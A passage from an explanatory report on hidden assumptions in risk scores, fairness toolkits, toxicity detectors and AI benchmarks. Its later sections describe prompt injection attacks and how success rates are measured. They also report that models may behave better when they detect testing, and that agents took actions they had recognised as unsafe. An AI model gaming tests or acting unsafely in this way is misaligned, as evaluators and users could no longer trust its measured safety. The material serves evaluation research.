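Michigan's threshold was 14, so a score of 20 would set off an alert there but not at the other three hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases it caught. The model ranked patients by risk most accurately where sepsis was rarest, perhaps because more of the cases at those hospitals began in the emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict. A nine-hospital study of the model's first version, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

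Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. All four systems in their study had first fitted it to their own patients, so the results do not show how it performs without that step. Doctors could also see the alerts and may have ordered more tests and antibiotics because of them. The definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, so this could make the model look more accurate, although sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived. False alarms are still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next twelve hours. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

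### QRISK2 in British general practice

In 2016 a heart-risk calculator went wrong in Britain for a different reason. SystmOne, record software from the company TPP, included QRISK2, the score that was better calibrated than Framingham on 2 million British patients. General practitioners could let the software fill in the calculator from a patient's record, but in April TPP found that the software was doing this incorrectly.

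Medical records store diagnoses and habits as codes, and a calculator needs a list of which codes count as conditions or habits such as diabetes or smoking. If the list omits a code for diabetes, the calculator treats some diabetic patients as if they did not have diabetes. TPP's lists contained errors of this general kind. In a letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full* (2016), NHS England said that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate. Scores were correct if a doctor had cleared the boxes and typed in the facts by hand, or had used the online version. The errors affected up to 270,000 patients, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). TPP had disabled the calculator and then fixed it by June, according to the regulator's statement (MHRA, 2016).

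The SystmOne error was a software fault, not a lost assumption. QRISK2 suited British patients and doctors used it for its intended purpose, but SystmOne calculated it incorrectly. A doctor could have discovered this in minutes by entering one affected patient's details into the online version and comparing the results. The same check would not reveal that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate risk, because every correct copy of them gives the same number. The overestimate becomes visible only when that number is compared with patients' outcomes years later. TPP corrected the code lists without changing the equation, while the American organisations needed new data, new equations and new thresholds.

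Although the check was easy, the fault could have gone unnoticed for seven years. The average error was fairly small, so most scores must have looked plausible. As with a lost assumption, the main danger was to patients whose scores the error had moved across a threshold. NHS England told practices to begin with people not taking statins whose score rose from below 20% to 20% or more. Ardens, which supplies tools for general practices, later cited the episode as a reason to be cautious about building the next version, QRISK3, into record software.

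The corrected software could not give every patient the right score. Some patients had started statins because of a wrong score above 10%, and their new score was below 10%. But the statins had lowered their cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so the new score did not show what their risk would have been without the drug. NHS England suggested that doctors tell these patients that nobody knew their untreated score, and let them choose whether to stay on the statin or try stopping it.

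## Software libraries: assumptions fixed as default settings

TPP's calculator went wrong because the software did not work as its programmers intended. A software library, which is ready-made code that programmers install instead of writing their own, can work as intended and still mislead people. This can happen when its defaults, the settings it uses unless programmers choose others, contain a judgement that suited a different purpose.

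Scikit-learn is a popular library for building prediction models. Its logistic regression can give a probability, but the function that beginners usually learn first returns only yes or no, using a threshold of 50%. By the formula for thresholds, 50% is right only if a false alarm does as much harm as a true alarm does good. The researchers in the invented heart-failure study chose 20%. A programmer who rebuilt their equation with this function would send the nurse to 10 of the district hospital's 100 patients instead of 60, without ever choosing a threshold.

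Names and colours can also imply judgements. If a function is named after a legal concept, users may take its output for a legal finding, and if a report shows the result in green or red, they may not look at the number at all. The four-fifths rule, which began as a rough guide for American officials, has become a default in all these ways.

### The four-fifths rule

American law forbids some employment practices that look neutral but screen out one group more than another without good reason, an effect called disparate impact. In 1978 the federal agencies that enforced the law issued joint guidelines on hiring tests. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio would be 0.7, which is below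 the threshold of 0.8.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the four-fifths figure to Californian guidance from 1972 and quote an account of how its drafters compromised between "the 70% camp and the 90% camp". The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but the staff who had to enforce the guidance could not carry one out. The federal agencies needed a quick way to choose cases, since one of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. The agencies said the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

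The guidelines themselves allowed exceptions, particularly when there were few applicants. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim imagine a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio of the lower hiring rate to the higher is 0.67, which suggests a disparate impact on women. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been the same but would have suggested a disparate impact on men.

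In court, the ratio can serve only as one piece of evidence in the first of three steps. The plaintiff must first show a convincing disparity, and courts usually prefer tests of statistical significance for this. The employer can then argue that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a court can find disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and decline to find it when the ratio is below. They cite, among others, a 2014 case about a drug test that nearly all Boston police officers passed, in which a ratio well above 0.8 did not protect the city.

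### From a guideline to a function

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula, under which a data set has disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 times the majority's. Watkins and Chen describe what this left out. The formula turned what the agencies would generally regard as evidence into a definition, and extended it from employment to any yes-or-no decision. It also compares only two groups, and uses the majority as the reference instead of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 60% of a minority and 40% of the majority, the guidelines give a ratio of 0.67, but the formula gives 1.5, which does not count as disparate impact.

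Fairness toolkits, libraries for checking whether a model treats groups differently, then spread the formula to people who hadn't read the paper or the guidelines. The table shows Watkins and Chen's findings on four of these toolkits, with download counts up to February 2022.

| Toolkit | Name for the ratio | Suggests 80%? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No | 392,000 |
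| AI Fairness 360 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 179,000 |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes | 84,000 |
| Audit-AI | 4/5 test | Yes | 21,000 |

Audit-AI's documentation called the four-fifths rule "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas passed a model if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), and used the same range for other measures, such as the false positive rate, for which the 1978 guidelines set no tolerance.

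Whether a check counts approvals or rejections can decide the result. Suppose a bank's software screens new customers for fraud and approves 98% of one group and 92% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.94, well above the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths check. But the software rejects 8% of the second group and only 2% of the first, a rate four times as high. With 1,000 customers in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times, so a significance test of the kind courts use would easily detect it. The four-fifths check, applied to approvals, can't flag any gap if the software approves more than 80% of every group, because the ratio is then always above 0.8.

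Comparing success rates makes sense for a scarce job that most applicants will not get. Rejection rates matter more when approval is normal and rejection means having no bank account. Comparing success rates can also make a small difference look large when very few people succeed. Raghavan and Kim point out that selection rates of 2% and 1.5% fail the four-fifths rule, although they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 90% and 73% pass. They doubt that the first case is the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

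Toolkits also changed when people apply the rule. Officials used it to review an employer's past decisions. Developers use it while building a model, and some programs automatically search for the most accurate model whose ratio stays above 0.8. Making the ratio a target can make it a less reliable measure of fairness, an example of Goodhart's law. A developer can choose a cut-off score at which both groups pass at similar rates, even though the model ranks most of one group below most of the other. If the employer then interviews people from the top of the list, the lower-ranked group may hardly benefit from having passed. Still, a model that has to meet the ratio may well treat groups more evenly than an unchecked one, as long as nobody mistakes a pass for proof of legality.

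Installed copies of Aequitas will keep using 0.8 even if the guidelines are rescinded. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported for Courthouse News that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of them. According to National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

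### The World Privacy Forum's review

Governments have recommended some of these toolkits. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the research group World Privacy Forum, examined more than 30 guides, questionnaires, catalogues and software packages, mostly from governments and international bodies. Eighteen met its definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of these, or "more than 38%", mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule and two methods of explaining a model's output, SHAP and LIME.

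The 38% counts documents that mention a questionable method, so it doesn't show how many people used one wrongly. The mentions vary widely. Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP itself, while Chile's standard terms for buying AI only say that LIME could be used. The US Government Accountability Office is on the list because its framework names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider. Singapore's monetary authority is also on the list, although one of its documents warns that SHAP and LIME may introduce bias of their own.

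The press dropped this qualification almost immediately. VentureBeat's headline, *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, omits it, and Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* uses the same phrase. Andrews wrote in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws".

Only one of the eighteen tools in the review appears to name the four-fifths rule, but others recommend, by brand name, a toolkit that contains it. An official could therefore pass on the 80% threshold without having heard of the rule. The OECD's online catalogue had 15 entries that used or referred to one of the three measures. The OECD's head of AI governance, Karine Perset, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. That position is reasonable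 for a catalogue, but visitors may well take a toolkit's presence on the OECD's website as a recommendation.

### Reading SHAP and LIME

SHAP divides a model's prediction for one person among the model's inputs. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 to measure each player's contribution to a team. The method starts from a comparison case, switches the inputs one at a time to the person's actual values, records how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

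Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 32% risk of readmission for patients with both earlier admissions and a long stay, and 20% for everyone else. For a patient with both, SHAP divides the extra 12 percentage points between the two inputs. Whichever input is added first contributes nothing, and the second contributes all 12. SHAP averages over both orders, so each input gets 6 points.

With a shorter stay, the model would have given 20%, because the extra risk applies only to patients with both features. A doctor who sees "+6" next to the long stay might wrongly conclude that it would have given 26%. The 6 is also not evidence that sending the patient home earlier would have been safer. As with PREDICT's input for blood pressure medication, changing a model's input is different from changing what happens to a patient.

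How the points are divided also depends on the comparison case. The split of 6 and 6 comes from comparing the patient with someone who had neither a long stay nor earlier admissions. In a hospital where nearly everyone stays a long time, it might be more natural to compare the patient with someone who had a long stay but no earlier admissions, and then the admissions get all 12 points. The library has to use some comparison, and a chart of the results may not show which one.

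LIME explains a model's prediction for a patient by randomly varying the patient's data, recording the model's prediction for each variation, and fitting a simple equation to the variations closest to the original. Because the variations are random, running LIME twice on the same patient can produce two different explanations. The simple equation may also fit a complicated model badly.

Kaye and Dixon call both methods faulty. This seems too harsh for SHAP, since 6 and 6 is the correct answer to Shapley's question, but people read it as the answer to a different one. According to Kaye and Dixon's summary of a 2020 survey of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, many who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. Practice may have improved since then. Later research in the review also raises the possibility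 that people who receive an explanation with an AI recommendation do not consider the explanation when they decide.

Misreading SHAP values does little harm if a developer only wants to find mistakes in a model. If the patient's record number contributes most to a predicted readmission risk, something is wrong with the model, whatever the exact size of the contribution. Misreading matters much more when a bank uses SHAP values to tell a customer what to change to get a loan.

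### Detectors and the base rate

Oversight libraries are packages that people install to test, filter or monitor AI systems. Many contain a detector, which scores each message or action and flags those above a threshold. The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful cases are, which the library's developers cannot know for every user.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its developers test it on a collection in which 10% of the messages are harmful. In a million such messages, it would flag 95,000 harmful ones and 9,000 harmless ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. The table shows how this percentage falls when harmful messages are rarer.

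| Harmful messages | Correct flags per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In every row, the detector catches 95% of harmful messages and has the same AUC. A developer who writes "91% of flags are correct" in the documentation may be reporting the test result accurately, but that figure depends as much on how common harmful messages were in the test collection as on the detector. For half the flags to be correct when one message in 10,000 is harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%. A rate that low is hard even to measure, because a test on 10,000 harmless messages would produce only about one false alarm.

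A detector can be useful even when 99% of its flags are wrong, depending on how the flags are used. If people review them, the detector in the last row has reduced a million messages to about 10,000 and kept 95 of the 100 harmful ones. With the same detector, threshold and library, software that instead closes the account behind each flagged message would close 9,999 innocent accounts and 95 guilty ones, if each message came from a different account.

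### Perspective, a score that changed under its users

Perspective is a free online service that rates how toxic a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a part of Google, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to measure online abuse, remove toxic text from language models' training data, or test how toxic the models' output was.

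Jigsaw adjusted its toxicity scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance that a comment in that collection was toxic, the chance would be different on an ordinary website. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3. If only 1 comment in 100 is toxic, the odds are 99 times lower, which gives a probability of about 2%. Jigsaw offered guidance on thresholds, but researchers had validated those thresholds for particular texts and tasks. According to Hartmann and colleagues, people often picked a cut-off such as 0.7 for each study and did not report it.

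Perspective also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers, and said that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text fragments that researchers use to test language models. At a threshold of 0.5, 21,744 of the fragments counted as toxic when the dataset's creators scored them in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023.

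The newer scores may have been better. Insults and coded language change, and an early version of Perspective had rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, a fault Jigsaw itself disclosed. But researchers often compared new models' scores with published scores for older ones. For one method of making models less toxic, the main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although the text was the same. Anyone who compared a new method with the old 33.2% would have credited the method with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective.

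Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark then about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone who just wanted one of them would probably have made the same choice.

Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. This makes no difference for a short comment, but an essay that turns abusive in its third paragraph would be scored only on its polite opening. Another problem occurs when developers use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. Perspective tends to rate African-American English as more toxic than it is, so filtering removes too much of it. The model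 then learns to avoid this language and gets a better toxicity score from Perspective as a result.

It will soon be impossible to repeat these checks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, which preserve a record of one version but cannot be used to score new text.

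The alternatives have similar problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits the definition of toxicity used to label it. OpenAI's moderation service has a "latest" setting, and the model under that setting can change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, let users define what to flag themselves. This leaves the judgement to people who know what they need, but they then have to track every change to their wording.

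### Why maintainers set defaults

The maintainers of these libraries have good reasons to make choices for their users. Perspective spread partly because it was easy to use. It needed no text preparation and returned one number in a tenth of a second. Jigsaw also documented it better than most companies document such services, which Hartmann and colleagues caution is partly why its faults are well known. Shared settings also make results easier to compare, which is already difficult because two programs for running the same benchmark can give different scores.

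Without a default, users have to choose a setting themselves and may choose badly. Researchers using Perspective, for example, chose ad hoc cut-offs, whereas a documented default would at least have been the same in every study. The four-fifths rule was a default for officials who could not do a significance test, and for them it was probably better than nothing.

Fairlearn's maintainers, by contrast, named their function after what it calculates, suggested no threshold, and warned against carrying measures from one setting to another. Watkins and Chen praise these choices, but they also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 instead.

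## AI benchmark scores: assumptions about what a test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are also software, so anyone can download the tasks, run them on a model and get a percentage. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of programming tasks. Someone who concludes that it could do most of a programmer's work has assumed five things:

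1. The questions are sound, so the scoring program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.
2. The model had not seen the questions or answers before.
3. The test has construct validity, which means that it measures the ability in its name.
4. Any comparison with people uses a suitable group of people.
5. The model will work under conditions like those of the test.

A good score on a safety benchmark shows that a model is safe only under similar assumptions.

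### Faulty and leaked programming tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. The score became a standard figure in announcements of new models. The score also mattered for safety, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls this kind of ability a key component of the company's "Medium" risk level for models that act on their own.

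OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In about 75 of these, the hidden tests required something that the task description left out. For example, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

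A model that solved every task except these 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only 2.7 points for improvement. Faults like these make models look less capable than they are, which is more dangerous in a risk assessment than making them look more capable.

Leaked answers can raise a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce parts of the original fix or description word for word.

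OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, though developers had been presenting these gains as progress in programming. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because OpenAI did not estimate how much of the latest rise, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, came from memorization.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. In an example from the technology news site The Decoder, the task description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later.

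### Construct validity

Even sound questions that no model has seen may measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark creators had guarded against this. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers, selected from 46,114 at six leading conferences by keyword and with the help of a language model.

About 78% of the reviewed papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.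 A benchmark can also be valid even if its creators never showed that it was.

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems, and Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of that subject. But its creators also described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning", and readers can easily take a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with logic.

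Psychologists have long had a way to check claims about what a test measures, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a "reasoning" test ranks models exactly as a general knowledge test does, it is unclear whether it measures a separate ability.

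### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the claim. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, but OpenAI did not document how it converted that score to a percentile.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the February exam failed the one in July. The table shows where the same score falls in other groups.

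| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, since the exam's administrators do not publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, took the average from official figures, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. On these assumptions, about 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4's 298, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 in every 100 who pass, 31, or 45%, score below GPT-4.

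No single row is the correct one. A candidate who scores 270 is at the bottom of the last group but can still become a lawyer. GPT-4 scored 28 points higher, so the choice of comparison group affects the claim that it beat nine candidates in ten, but not the claim that it could pass. The researchers who ran the original exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

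Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly but had doubts about the essays. Lawyers who had co-written the original study graded them. They did not report using an official marking guide, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

### From the test to everyday use

GPT-4's score also depended on how the examiner asked the questions. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when told only to answer them, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. A member of the public asking about a legal problem is unlikely to supply worked examples and will not offer four answers to choose from.

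Test conditions affect results even more in security tests. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. VentureBeat reports that one such attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attackers would have succeeded within 200 attempts.

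*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) based its headline on a test of this later model in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Real attackers look for scenarios that the testers missed, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested than in ordinary use. The article also reported a different test, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

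### Safety benchmarks and general ability

More capable models tend to score higher on many kinds of tests, including some safety benchmarks. A developer can therefore train a larger model and present its better safety score as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many benchmarks make this possible.

One study combined the results of twelve ability tests on 26 chat models into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer result.

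| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
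| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top three benchmarks track general ability at least as closely as the ability tests track each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that tracking general ability was a problem for around half of the safety benchmarks. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability, while tests of behaviour need not. Research on agents (models that take actions with tools) fits this distinction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several tests in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

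The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain is overconfident, yet it scores better, at 0.10. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

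Clear instructions from a benchmark's creators do not always prevent misuse. BBQ tests for social bias by asking questions that the accompanying text does not answer, so the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined. It also includes control questions that the text does answer, which mainly test reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, performance on these control questions correlated at 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

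A high correlation is a reason to doubt that a developer has made special progress in safety, but the model may still be safer. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, a hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions should prefer one with a higher TruthfulQA score, whatever produced that score. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, and argue that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability will not solve. Their estimate of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They include GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, because its creators hoped it would help research on supervising very capable AI.

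In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where it judged 96% of harmless records to be unsafe. AgentHarm gives the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it, so part of Llama's good result may be due to incompetence. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo did worse than Llama on GPQA, which the researchers use as a measure of general knowledge, and also scored badly on AgentHarm.

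R-Judge's main score has a fault of its own. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about correlations like those in the table. Their first seven models showed an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

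Few safety benchmarks are explicit about such limits. Of the 210 that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed, 79% mainly reported pass or fail rates, and only 34% specified which risks they left out. The rates also omit how common each kind of request is. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. Multiplying each by the share that the model did not refuse gives about one unsafe answer in 91,000 requests for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate. The two refusal rates look similar, but the second problem would come up six times as often. (This assumes that real requests are as easy to recognise as the test ones.)

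### Attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a model to do something it should not. It means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. In general,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts).

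Real attempts are not independent in this way. The table compares the formula with results for strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Actual success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded on 1% of targets and never on the rest, the success rate would be 1% after one attempt and after 100. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding on any target, the rate would rise to 63% after 100 attempts. A published rate of 1% per attempt could mean anything from 1% to 63% over 100 attempts, or more if attackers learn from their failures.

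Comparing attack success rates for different numbers of attempts can rank models in the wrong order. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for several models on one benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so comparing that rate with the 15-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 would make Sol look safer.

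Researchers have made the same mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. Because the new method had 392 attempts per request and the old one had only one, these figures cannot show that the new method is better, although it may be.

The judge that decides whether an attack worked, usually another AI model, can also distort a comparison. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two systems actually succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. For the second, it catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives 46%. The second system looks much safer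 even though both are equally vulnerable.

Some requests labeled harmful may not be harmful. One study reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models for requests that supposedly broke the company's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests and found that only one clearly broke the rules.

Developers do not publish enough to correct for all this. In a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic gave rates for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on its own test of known attacks, and Google gave no results for prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison warned that even 6,000 failed attempts to attack a model give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach (Willison, 2026).

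### When a rough ranking is enough

Despite these faults, benchmarks often rank models usefully. In the safetywashing study, one capability score accounted for 71% of the variation between chat models across twelve different tests, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Wang and colleagues also found that combined scores on GPQA and MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks, although neither test involves using tools or dealing with a customer.

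Faulty tasks tend to lower every model's score, which can leave the ranking unchanged, as happened with the doubled percentages at the district hospital. They also cannot fully explain very large gains. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Going from failing every broken task to passing all of them would account for only about 30 of those 57 points. The rest must come from sound tasks, and OpenAI found far fewer signs of leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

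A rough ranking is enough for a developer who wants to pick three models out of thirty and try them on the company's own code, because a poor choice wastes only an afternoon. But a 500-task benchmark can't reliably separate a model that scores 80% from one that scores 81%, because the margin of error on each score is about 3.5 points.

Knowing how models rank is not enough to set a threshold either. Suppose a laboratory had decided to add safeguards once a model solved 85% of SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved every sound task but failed the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty would have scored below 85%, and the laboratory would not have added the safeguards.

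## METR's time horizon: assumptions behind an intuitive unit

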